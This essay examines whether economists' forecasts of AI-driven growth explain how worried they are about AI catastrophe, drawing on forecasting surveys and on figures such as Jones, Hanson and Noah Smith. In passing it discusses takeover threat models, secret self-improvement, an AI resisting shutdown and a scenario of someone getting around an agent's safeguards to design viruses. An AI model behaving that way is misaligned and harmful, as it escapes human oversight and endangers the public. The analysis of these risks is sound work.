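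Both camps expected AI to remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that could do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both thought that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would be far from normal. They agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still be unreliable at booking flights by then. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast now looks too cautious, at least for mathematics and computer science, because OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis less than a year after they made it.

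Both camps also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They thought AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits. They also thought governments should watch for secret, rapid self-improvement by AI systems, which they considered potentially catastrophic.

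Both camps also thought that the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, partly because it teaches people about the technology's risks and helps them build defences. If they are right, slow diffusion has a safety drawback as well as a benefit, because defenders get less practice while attackers go ahead.

The two camps disagree about strong AGI. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it. They think other controls will fail against such AI unless researchers solve alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan think that building it will require slow feedback from the real world, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two camps had much the same expectations for the next few years, so near-term growth can't explain why they differed greatly about catastrophe. Their beliefs about later capability,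 and about whether people could control it, can explain the difference.

### Which risks depend on slow growth

Slow growth can have several causes, but most progress economists who forecast it expect the cause to be slow adoption of AI. The table shows how slow adoption would affect different dangers.

| Danger | What it requires | Effect of slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents from hasty use in hospitals or power grids | Many organisations give AI critical work | Fewer accidents, and more time to correct faults |
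| Gradual loss of human control over the economy | AI does most work and makes most decisions | Delays it |
| Extinction caused by an AI that no longer needs people | Machines can maintain power stations and chip factories | Delays it if robots also spread slowly |
| Cyberattacks and biological attacks | A few capable users | Little protection, and defenders may fall behind |
| Secret self-improvement at an AI company | Automated research and enough chips | Little |
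| Takeover through a company, government or army | A very capable system with access to power | Little |

Even where slow adoption helps, it mostly delays the danger. The AI Futures Project notes that even if the danger is 50 or 100 years away, people should take sensible steps now, just as people today wish earlier generations had acted on climate change and antibiotic resistance. Cowen's forecast of 2.5% growth could be right for decades, and a catastrophe could still follow.

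A company could build an AI system that escaped its control in a year when the economy grew by 2%. To judge the risk of a takeover, it is more useful to look at what the most capable systems can do and whether their developers can control them than at the growth rate. The risk of misuse is easier to judge from whether defenders are keeping up with attackers.

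## Economists whose views break the pattern

Some people's views fit the speed explanation exactly. Cowen expects half a percentage point of extra growth and isn't much worried about catastrophe. William MacAskill has bet on explosive growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, his 2025 essay with Fin Moorhouse, warns that AI could squeeze a century of technological change into a decade, and lists AI takeover and new weapons among the dangers. MacAskill worked on existential risk long before he made the bet, so his worry may have come before his forecast.

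Other people expect explosive growth but aren't very worried about AI risk, or expect gradual growth and worry anyway. The table sorts nine people by how fast they expect growth to be and gives the years of the statements used to place them. Those in the top row think bottlenecks or other limits will prevent explosive growth or delay it for a long time. Those in the bottom row think AI will make growth explosive once it can do most human work.

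| | Little concern about catastrophe | Real concern about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | Tyler Cowen (2025, 2026) | Charles Jones (2025, 2026), Samuel Hammond (2023), Matt Clancy (2023) |
| Fast growth | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), Matthew Barnett (2023, 2025), Robin Hanson (2008, 2016) | William MacAskill (2025, 2026) |

### Explosive growth without alarm

Erdil and Besiroglu, whose growth review gave some of the best arguments for explosive growth, left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that spring, they were convinced that explosive growth was coming, but they thought an intelligence explosion implausible and the usual framing of alignment wrong. Besiroglu compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines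 became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed in the same period, and growth came from the combination. He expects very clever AI to be, similarly, one of many changes.

Erdil thought AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by about 2045, and Besiroglu thought it would happen roughly five years sooner. Besiroglu reasoned from the previous decade, when AI gained a major ability about every three years, first games, then language, then reasoning. Each step took roughly a thousand times more training compute. He thought the world could manage perhaps another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase before data centres, power plants and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that increase would produce one more major ability, but AI might still need several, such as staying coherent over very long tasks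 and acting on its own.

This view depends mostly on growth being gradual. If growth requires robots, power stations and changes in every industry, a single laboratory's AI can't quickly take over the world from a data centre, and people will discover its faults as growth proceeds. But growth that starts gradually can still become explosive, which would leave people little time to correct mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu may also have been calm because they thought the most capable systems were twenty years away.

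They gave those dates before the advances of 2026. The mathematical proofs of that autumn are weaker evidence against the dates than they may seem, since Erdil had told Patel that AI had been good at complex reasoning since the early chess programs. The growing length of the software tasks that AI can finish is stronger evidence, because they thought autonomy might be one of the missing abilities. Besiroglu also wanted to see autonomy outside software, such as an AI that could download a newly released video game and play it to the end with no guides to learn from. Both men also have a commercial interest, as heavy regulation of automation would hurt their company.

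Matthew Barnett, their co-founder at Mechanize, has also argued that society will respond to AI risk. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, he criticized the many stories of AI catastrophe in which the public and politicians fail to see the danger. He noted that AI risk was already getting attention and expected more regulation as the systems grew more capable. In March 2025, he and Erdil argued in an essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and relatively little from automating research. If so, the public would see the change happening.

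Barnett and Cowen reach similar conclusions about the danger of AI despite holding nearly opposite views of institutions. Cowen thinks institutions are too slow to make much use of AI, while Barnett expects them to notice a threat and respond to it. Both could be right about different institutions, but a government that takes years to approve a drug may also take years to agree on rules for AI.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made the most extreme growth forecast. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagined engineers copying human brains into computers and running the copies as workers. He estimated that the economy might then double every month or so, which would multiply it about 4,000 times in a year. If concern about AI risk rose with expected growth, Hanson would be among the most worried economists.

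Robin Hanson is not worried that one AI will take over, because he expects many competing AIs. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, Hanson argued that useful improvements come in many small pieces from many firms, which copy and trade them, so no single system would get far enough ahead to overpower the rest. The LessWrong discussion *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* includes a strong version of this argument. An AI becomes superintelligent only after it has outgrown its rivals, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the early growth. The reply is that owners could easily miss it, because developers don't know what their models can do during training or for some time afterwards.

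That reply gives a strong reason why one company might overlook a dangerous ability, but a takeover by one system also requires every rival to stay behind. Competition does nothing to prevent misuse, however, and a terrorist has more systems to choose from when there are many capable AIs. Hanson also disagrees with most people who worry about AI over what would count as a loss. He regards AIs with values unlike ours as descendants, like each human generation that has replaced the values of the one before.

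It is also misleading to call Hanson's expectations simply fast, because he expects astonishing growth after machines can replace people but a long wait before they can. Erdil told Patel that extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated, as Hanson likes to do, implies that full automation will take centuries. Someone who puts the dangerous period that far off has less reason to worry now, whatever he thinks about competing AIs.

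### Gradual growth and real concern

Jones is the most important exception of the opposite kind, because much of the case for gradual growth rests on his weak-link model. In his May 2026 slides, he concluded that growth could "explode — but slowly". His example was self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005.

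Jones is much less relaxed about the danger. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he described two kinds of catastrophic risk. The first is misuse. He said nuclear weapons were barely manageable because only a couple of groups needed watching, and he doubted that the world would be safe if each of its 8 billion people had a red button. The second is that AI is an alien form of intelligence. He said that if astronomers spotted a spaceship near Pluto heading for Earth, he would be excited at first and then think there was perhaps a 10% chance of it ending badly.

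The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a 0.3% risk of death from Covid, and Jones suspected that the chance of a bad outcome from AI was higher than 0.3%. His rough guess was that AI companies together spent about $1 billion a year on safety. He thought $100 billion would be easy to justify, so society was probably underinvesting by a factor of a hundred. He put the question to economists again that October, according to the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

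He also suggested taxing the chips that train AI models and spending the revenue on safety research. Demand was so strong that a 10% tax would do little, so he floated a tax of ten times the chips' price. He admitted that this would delay cures for cancer. He answered the objection that China would race ahead by saying that China doesn't want to kill everyone either, and that independent inspectors could check whether both countries were taxing chips.

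Jones said that trying OpenAI's reasoning model o1 Pro had made him ask about underinvestment. In late 2024 he gave it a growth problem that had taken him a couple of hours at his whiteboard that morning. It produced five pages of equations and the right answer in five minutes, and he realised that AI was changing much faster than he had thought. His alarm came from this jump in capability, while American income per person was still growing on the 2% trend he had been charting since his doctoral dissertation.

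By mid-2026 Jones had gone on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI company Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Tiku (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that some observers worry corporate backing can distort how economists approach their work. Jones had publicly stated his concern months before he took the job, so the job can't have caused it, and his chip tax would be very costly for his new employer. But his future statements about AI risk will be harder to treat as independent evidence.

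Jones is also a less clear example of slow expectations than the table suggests. In the San Francisco talk, he said he was persuaded that AI would change things profoundly over the next 25 years, or by about 2050. Erdil's date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. So both expected great economic change at about the same time, but Jones wanted a hundred times more spending on safety, while Erdil rejected the standard way of framing the problem. Expected speed can't explain that difference. A better explanation is that Jones worries about what a few people could do with a very capable AI.

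Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, separates AI capability from economic growth even more clearly. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, which the foundation published in 2023, he wrote that an intelligence explosion is coming but that he struggled to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year, even with cheap fusion power.

One of his reasons is that people only want so much of anything. A pizzeria might put its profits into making pizza ever more cheaply, but its customers eventually get sick of pizza and buy hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. He also draws on work by Thomas Philippon, who finds that technology improves by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If an index of technology stands at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, growth starts at 2% but falls to 1% by the time the index reaches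 200. If AI raised the yearly gain to 30 points, growth would start at 30% and drop to 15% within three and a half years. Hammond remarks that AI can't cure cancer twice, and on this view a great invention gives a burst of fast growth that fades.

Even if these economic arguments are right, they don't make a catastrophe less likely. Consumers' limited appetite for more goods doesn't make an AI model any less able to design a virus. The Foundation for American Innovation essay mentions catastrophe only in passing, as in "assuming humanity isn't simply replaced". Its stronger warning is about institutions, which Hammond doubts could survive even a fraction of the pace that growth theorists describe. He compares the 10% annual growth that poor countries have achieved to a car going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, which a passenger can survive. Going from 60 to 600 in the same time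 can kill. Hammond did take the danger of catastrophe seriously, having called in *Politico* in May 2023 for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

Clancy is a weaker exception. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he asked whether faster science is still worth having if it also helps people engineer pandemics. He built a model that subtracts the expected damage from the gains in income and health. He found that the benefits clearly exceed the damage if he left out the remote chance that civilisation ends. Once he included that chance, the answer depended on whose forecasts of extinction he used and how much he valued the distant future.

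The paper is about biology and does not depend on how fast AI makes the economy grow. Clancy thought explosive growth unlikely in his debate with Besiroglu, but he still treated catastrophic misuse as a harm that could, on some forecasts, outweigh the benefits of progress.

### Noah Smith's change of mind

The blogger Noah Smith announced in early 2026 that he had changed his mind, and such a change is a better test than these comparisons between people. A couple of months earlier, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) had compared people making predictions about a godlike AI to ants five million years ago asking what humans would do to their anthills. He thought then that superintelligence would probably coexist peacefully with people.

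Smith wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, that he was much more worried about an AI catastrophe than he had been in 2023. In December 2025 he had put the risk of human extinction at 0.1%. In a later interview with Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he put the risk of either extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%.

Those two figures measure different things. The tenfold rise comes from Smith's estimates of the chance of collapse. He said in hindsight that his earlier estimate would "maybe" have been 1%. He declined to estimate the chance that survivors could never rebuild.

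The 10% figure is also a weak measurement, because it came partly from AI models that Smith had pressed to go higher. He asked several leading models for their estimates, which started at about 1.5%, and raised one consideration after another until he had "badgered" them up to 10%, where the estimates stopped rising. He then saw that answers in a 2023 survey of forecasters clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people had better act as if the second group were right. It is safer to conclude that Smith went from thinking the risk negligible to thinking it serious.

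He was more specific about his reasons than about his number. In 2023 he had thought of AI as a chatbot, which could hurt people only by talking to them. He hadn't foreseen agents that could write and run their own code and work alone for long periods while still following a person's instructions. He now expects AI to resemble a genie before it resembles a god, and he thinks the genie is more dangerous because it grants anyone's wishes. In his main scenario, an angry teenager gets around an agent's safeguards and has it set up a shell company, design a hundred versions of a deadly virus with a long incubation period, and order them from a laboratory.

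Smith bases the biological part of this story on a test of practical laboratory problems, on which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and Smith says he is not an expert in biology. He told Shapira he would lower his estimate if he saw evidence that such viruses are very hard to make or that safeguards are hard to get around.

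Smith is less troubled by some things that frighten other people. He still thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to kill anyone. Reports of AI agents disobeying their users lower his estimate of the risk, because a disobedient agent might refuse to help a murderer and because society would see small failures as a warning before large ones happened. He also worries that AI could one day shut down the software that runs farm machinery, but he ranks this lower because many companies make AI and people could use another model to repair the damage. Hanson relies on the same diversity of AIs to rule out a takeover, but it doesn't reassure Smith about viruses, since one released virus is enough to cause a catastrophe.

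Smith offered no growth forecast with either estimate. In September 2026, months after his revision, he still called the 15% growth in MacAskill's bet extreme. So his concern rose about tenfold with no sign that he had come to expect a boom. He does expect rapid adoption in virology research, where he thinks competition will push laboratories to take people out of the work, but that could happen without visibly affecting GDP.

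Jones seems to have moved in the same direction. Smith told Shapira that Jones once expected AI's great benefits and great dangers to arrive together, but now expects the dangers first. Jones says much the same in slides.

### Growth, capability and the choice of cases

How fast these people expect AI to improve matches their level of worry about AI risk better than how fast they expect the economy to grow. Erdil, Besiroglu and Hanson all expected machines to take decades or longer to match human workers, and none of them was very worried. Jones, Hammond and MacAskill expected or had already seen rapid gains in what AI can do, and all three were worried. Cowen is the clear exception, because he expects rapid gains in capability but remains calm. Barnett and Clancy are harder to place.

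The capability version of the hypothesis fits these economists better partly because of how they were selected. Most are included because their growth forecasts clash with their level of concern, and any of them who also expects capability and growth to move at different speeds will automatically match that version. The changes of mind by Jones and Smith are better evidence, because in both cases greater concern followed new AI abilities. But there are only two such cases, and economists who have become less worried about AI are seldom invited onto programmes like *Doom Debates* to say so, so changes in the other direction may go unrecorded.

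For the same reason, the table can't measure how closely growth forecasts and concern go together. Seven of the nine people in it contradict the hypothesis, and the correlation between expecting fast growth and worrying about catastrophe is about −0.55. Taken literally, that would mean expecting explosive economic growth makes people less afraid of AI.

Suppose that, of 100 progress economists, 40 expect slow growth and are calm, 40 expect fast growth and are worried, and 10 fall into each of the other two groups. The true correlation between expected growth and worry is 0.6, which is strong. A writer who interviewed all 20 exceptions and only two economists from each of the larger groups would find a correlation of −0.67. Measuring the real relationship would require choosing people before knowing their views and asking them all the same questions about growth, capability and risk.

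## What forecasting studies show about the sources of disagreement

Two research teams have run parts of such a test. In 2023, one team asked forecasters and AI specialists about catastrophe, but its participants did not include progress economists. Another team published economists' answers to a common set of questions about AI capability and growth in 2026, but did not ask them how likely a catastrophe was.

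### How economists answered in 2026

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. All but two of the economists specialised in AI, growth or technology, and 60% came from Europe. The researchers weighted the answers to match the experience and location of the economists they had invited.

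Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can load dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

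On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's average probability of rapid progress and its median forecasts of average yearly growth over the five years to 2030 or 2050.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050 if progress is rapid |
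|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast comes near explosive growth, even if machines outdo people at most work. If progress is rapid, the median economist gave only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s, though the economists' forecasts still imply that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, assumed AI that can do nearly all tasks and gave about even odds of growth above 30% in some year this century. The two starting points are not identical, but they are close enough that most of this gap must come from disagreement about economics.

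Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Some expected trade wars, ageing, lower immigration or climate change to offset part of the gain, and others pointed to shortages of energy and chips. The researchers' summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that several doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so before. Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth rates.

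The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts emphasised scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh all these obstacles. Some thought GDP might stop being a useful measure in such a changed world, or that the United States might no longer exist.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how good AI will be, or because they disagree about what AI of a given quality will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues measured both kinds of disagreement using variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. They worked in four steps:

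1. They asked each person for a low, middle and high growth forecast (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), both overall and for the rapid scenario, and fitted a bell curve to each set.
2. From those curves and the person's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate.
3. They pooled everyone's curves. This is like picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve, and repeating the draw many times.
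4. They divided the variance of the pooled growth rates into four parts, according to whether it came from the scenarios or from growth within them, and from one person's uncertainty or from differences between people.

They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Their overall forecasts are therefore 4.4% and about 2.8%, and they differ mainly because A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does. The table compares the results for A and B with those for the real economists.

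| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Invented forecasters | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the level of AI | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement about the level of AI | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

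Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 comes from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement between people accounts for 16.4% of the total, and about 98% of that is about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI capability. This disagreement puts a typical economist about 0.6 percentage points from the group's average growth forecast, compared with less than 0.1 points for disagreement about how capable AI will be. The other three groups show much the same pattern.

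The capability share is tiny partly because economists think capability makes little difference to growth. Suppose two economists expect growth of 2.3% without rapid progress and 3.3% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both expected growth of 20% under rapid progress, the same disagreement about its probability would put them 2.3 points apart. Disagreement about capability could therefore matter a great deal among people who think rapid progress would bring explosive growth. Karger and colleagues reduced the influence of these people by capping growth rates at 10% in the pooled distributions, which they did to stop outliers from dominating the variance.

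The method also understates disagreement about capability because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. The middle half of economists gave slow progress probabilities ranging from 17% to 60%, but the calculation counts the effects of this large disagreement about AI as economic. The median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. A rough calculation from these figures reassigns about two points of the 16.1% to capability, which raises capability's share of the disagreement from 2% to perhaps an eighth. Economic questions would still account for most of the disagreement.

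Some of those economic questions are not about AI. An economist who expects a recession or a sharp fall in immigration will forecast lower growth in every scenario, and this also counts as disagreement about growth at a given level of AI.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected published predictions, such as the extra 1.5 percentage points of yearly growth that economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in March 2023. He argued, a few months before the survey's publication, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought three economic questions were less important: how much AI affects the economy now, how fast it will spread, and how easily its output can replace human services.

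Cunningham and Karger could both be right, because they studied different people. Economists who publish forecasts each choose their own assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues accept that Acemoglu's low estimate and Trammell and Korinek's models of runaway growth share much of their economic theory but assume very different technology. According to AI Frontiers, the gap between the highest and lowest published forecasts is nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. The survey's respondents all considered the same three scenarios, and few held extreme views.

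Karger and colleagues also warn that respondents may have read the scenarios differently. Each scenario combines mental work with robotics, so two people who both considered "rapid" progress may have imagined different AI capabilities. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about economics is about AI, which would bring the result closer to Cunningham's view. Karger and colleagues think this effect was limited because respondents whose written answers departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

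That shared assumption could lower everyone's forecasts without creating much disagreement. If the economists pictured highly capable software but clumsy robots, their 3.5% forecast was for a weaker technology than the one in the scenario. The survey's forecasting page also prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them.

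Other comparisons also suggest that capability and growth forecasts are only weakly related. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% to 2030, while the rest expected 2.2%, and the two groups' ranges overlapped heavily. In February 2026, researchers gave a shorter version of the survey to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer questions about AI every month. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but the median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5% in both.

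Progress economists who think AI is more advanced can still expect slower growth. In spring 2025, Cowen thought AI was further along than Besiroglu did, but forecast much slower growth.

### Signs of risk in the growth survey

Karger and colleagues did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, but some respondents brought up catastrophic risks themselves. One economist warned that AI's capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to control them, which could lead to large-scale war or the misuse of bioweapons. Respondents with low growth forecasts mentioned the extreme risks of rapid progress less often than those with high forecasts. The speed explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because someone can leave a risk out of a written answer about GDP without thinking it unlikely.

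One of the high forecasters saw at least a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050, and so entered growth of −100% as the 10th percentile. Their best case was "material utopia for all", which they entered as growth of 20%. The belief that AI could change everything produced both the high growth forecast and the fear of catastrophe.

The low-end forecasts also suggest that the typical economist in the sample sees less than a 10% chance that AI will be wrecking the economy in the late 2040s, even if it outdoes people at most tasks by 2030. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 10th percentile for growth in those years was 1%. Someone who saw more than a 10% chance of AI wrecking the economy then should have given a negative number. These figures don't show whether the typical economist puts the risk at 5% or 0.1%. They also wouldn't reflect a collapse in the 2030s that left a small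 economy growing again by 2045.

Economists who forecast high growth did also expect more disruption to work. About 23% of the economists thought growth would reach at least 5% by 2030 if progress was rapid. In that scenario, their median forecast was that 46.6% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 58% among the other economists. Losing jobs to machines is, however, far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

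### The 2023 study of sceptics and worriers

Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Philip Tetlock and others had asked about catastrophe directly in April and May 2023, in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The researchers found the concerned participants, who were specialists, through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The researchers picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how common either view is.

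The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their views had hardly converged.

| Group | Median risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
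| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

The researchers then looked for short-term cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether the group now called METR would find that an AI system could operate autonomously, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. They calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

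The answer to a question can change one person's estimate a lot without bringing the two sides closer together. As an example of a fairly informative question, the researchers described a concerned participant who starts at 25%. One answer, with a one in five chance, would lower this person's estimate to about 6%, while the opposite answer would raise it to about 30%. The 5% figure is low because it averages over both answers and counts only changes that narrow the gap between the two sides.

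It is still evidence against a simple version of the speed explanation. If people disagreed about catastrophe mainly because they expected different things from AI over the next few years, learning what happened in those years should bring their views much closer. The two camps in the debate over AI as a normal technology likewise agreed on most near-term forecasts but disagreed about what would come later.

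The study identified four longer-term questions behind the disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The only source of disagreement directly about speed is how long AI will take to far surpass people, and that depends on how fast AI's capabilities improve, not how fast the economy grows. Speed also affects society's response, since a slower advance gives governments more time to act. But two people who agreed on every date could still disagree about what goals AI will have and whether it could kill everyone.

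The two sides also started from different views of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction improbable from the outset. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The two sides differed over standards of proof as well, with the concerned participants more willing to trust long theoretical arguments.

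An assumption of slow change, like Clancy's distrust of pure reason, could produce both a low growth forecast and a low estimate of risk. Someone who always starts from past rates will predict growth near 2% and will give extinction a very low probability, because humanity hasn't gone extinct. Superforecasters seem to reason this way about both subjects. They made up most of the sceptics in 2023, and in the 2026 survey they were the only group to give the historical trend as the main reason for their growth forecasts. Evidence that changes such a person's growth forecast won't necessarily change their risk estimate, unless it also makes them less inclined to start from past rates.

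Participants' beliefs also depended on their peers. Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The researchers think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests surprising new evidence, though social pressure could have the same effect.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer period and with a broader definition of disaster. The researchers asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned participants' was 40%. Many sceptics therefore thought AI could go very badly, but later or in ways short of extinction.

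This is the study's best evidence that timing matters, but the new question both added nine centuries and counted disasters that humanity could survive. A sceptic who thinks extinction is nearly impossible but widespread misery quite likely could answer 30% without expecting AI to develop any more slowly than the concerned participants do. The researchers would have had to ask about the same outcome over both periods to isolate the effect of timing.

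Many of the sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that people on the sceptical side saw a 1% risk as high.

### Later evidence on speed and risk

AI has since advanced faster than many forecasters predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran both studies, checked predictions for June 2025 from an earlier tournament that led to the 2023 collaboration. Participants underestimated AI's scores on three tests covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Specialists gave the results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters underestimated progress by more.

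This should reduce confidence in the superforecasters' dates for AI, and so in part of the sceptics' case. It should have much less effect on confidence in the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk, because short-term expectations explained so little of the gap. A forecaster who misjudges next year's test scores can still be right that killing everyone would be hard for an advanced AI.

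Another of the institute's 2025 studies connects capability with risk more directly. A panel of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had thought AI would not reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it did in early 2025. Like Noah Smith's change of mind, this finding links concern about biological misuse to what AI can do rather than to economic growth. An epidemic is a far more limited disaster than those in the 2023 study.

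The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel revised its expectations in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

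Both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's importance since the summer of 2025. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among people who answered both times, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Their forecasts may still have been too cautious. Both groups' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

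In the same survey, the groups that expected faster progress were more hopeful about AI.

| Group | Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

If expecting rapid gains in capability were enough to make people afraid of AI, the order of the groups should be reversed. But three group averages can't settle the matter, because the groups differ in many other ways, including how well they know the technology. Within each group, the people who expect faster gains could still be more afraid. A person can also expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe. For example, they might hope for cures to most diseases but worry about engineered viruses.

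In its update, the institute does not report whether the people who expect AGI soonest also give the highest probabilities of catastrophe. The capability version of the speed explanation depends on that correlation, and the growth version depends on a similar one between GDP forecasts and probabilities of catastrophe. The panel's members have already forecast both growth and AGI, so the institute could check for both correlations by asking the same people how likely they consider an existential catastrophe.

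## Where values and standards of proof enter

Suppose two people expect AI to raise growth to 10% a year and both see a 20% chance that it kills everyone. In a model by Charles Jones, one of them could rationally build it and the other refuse, purely because they disagree about how much rich people gain from more income.

### Jones's growth-versus-extinction calculation

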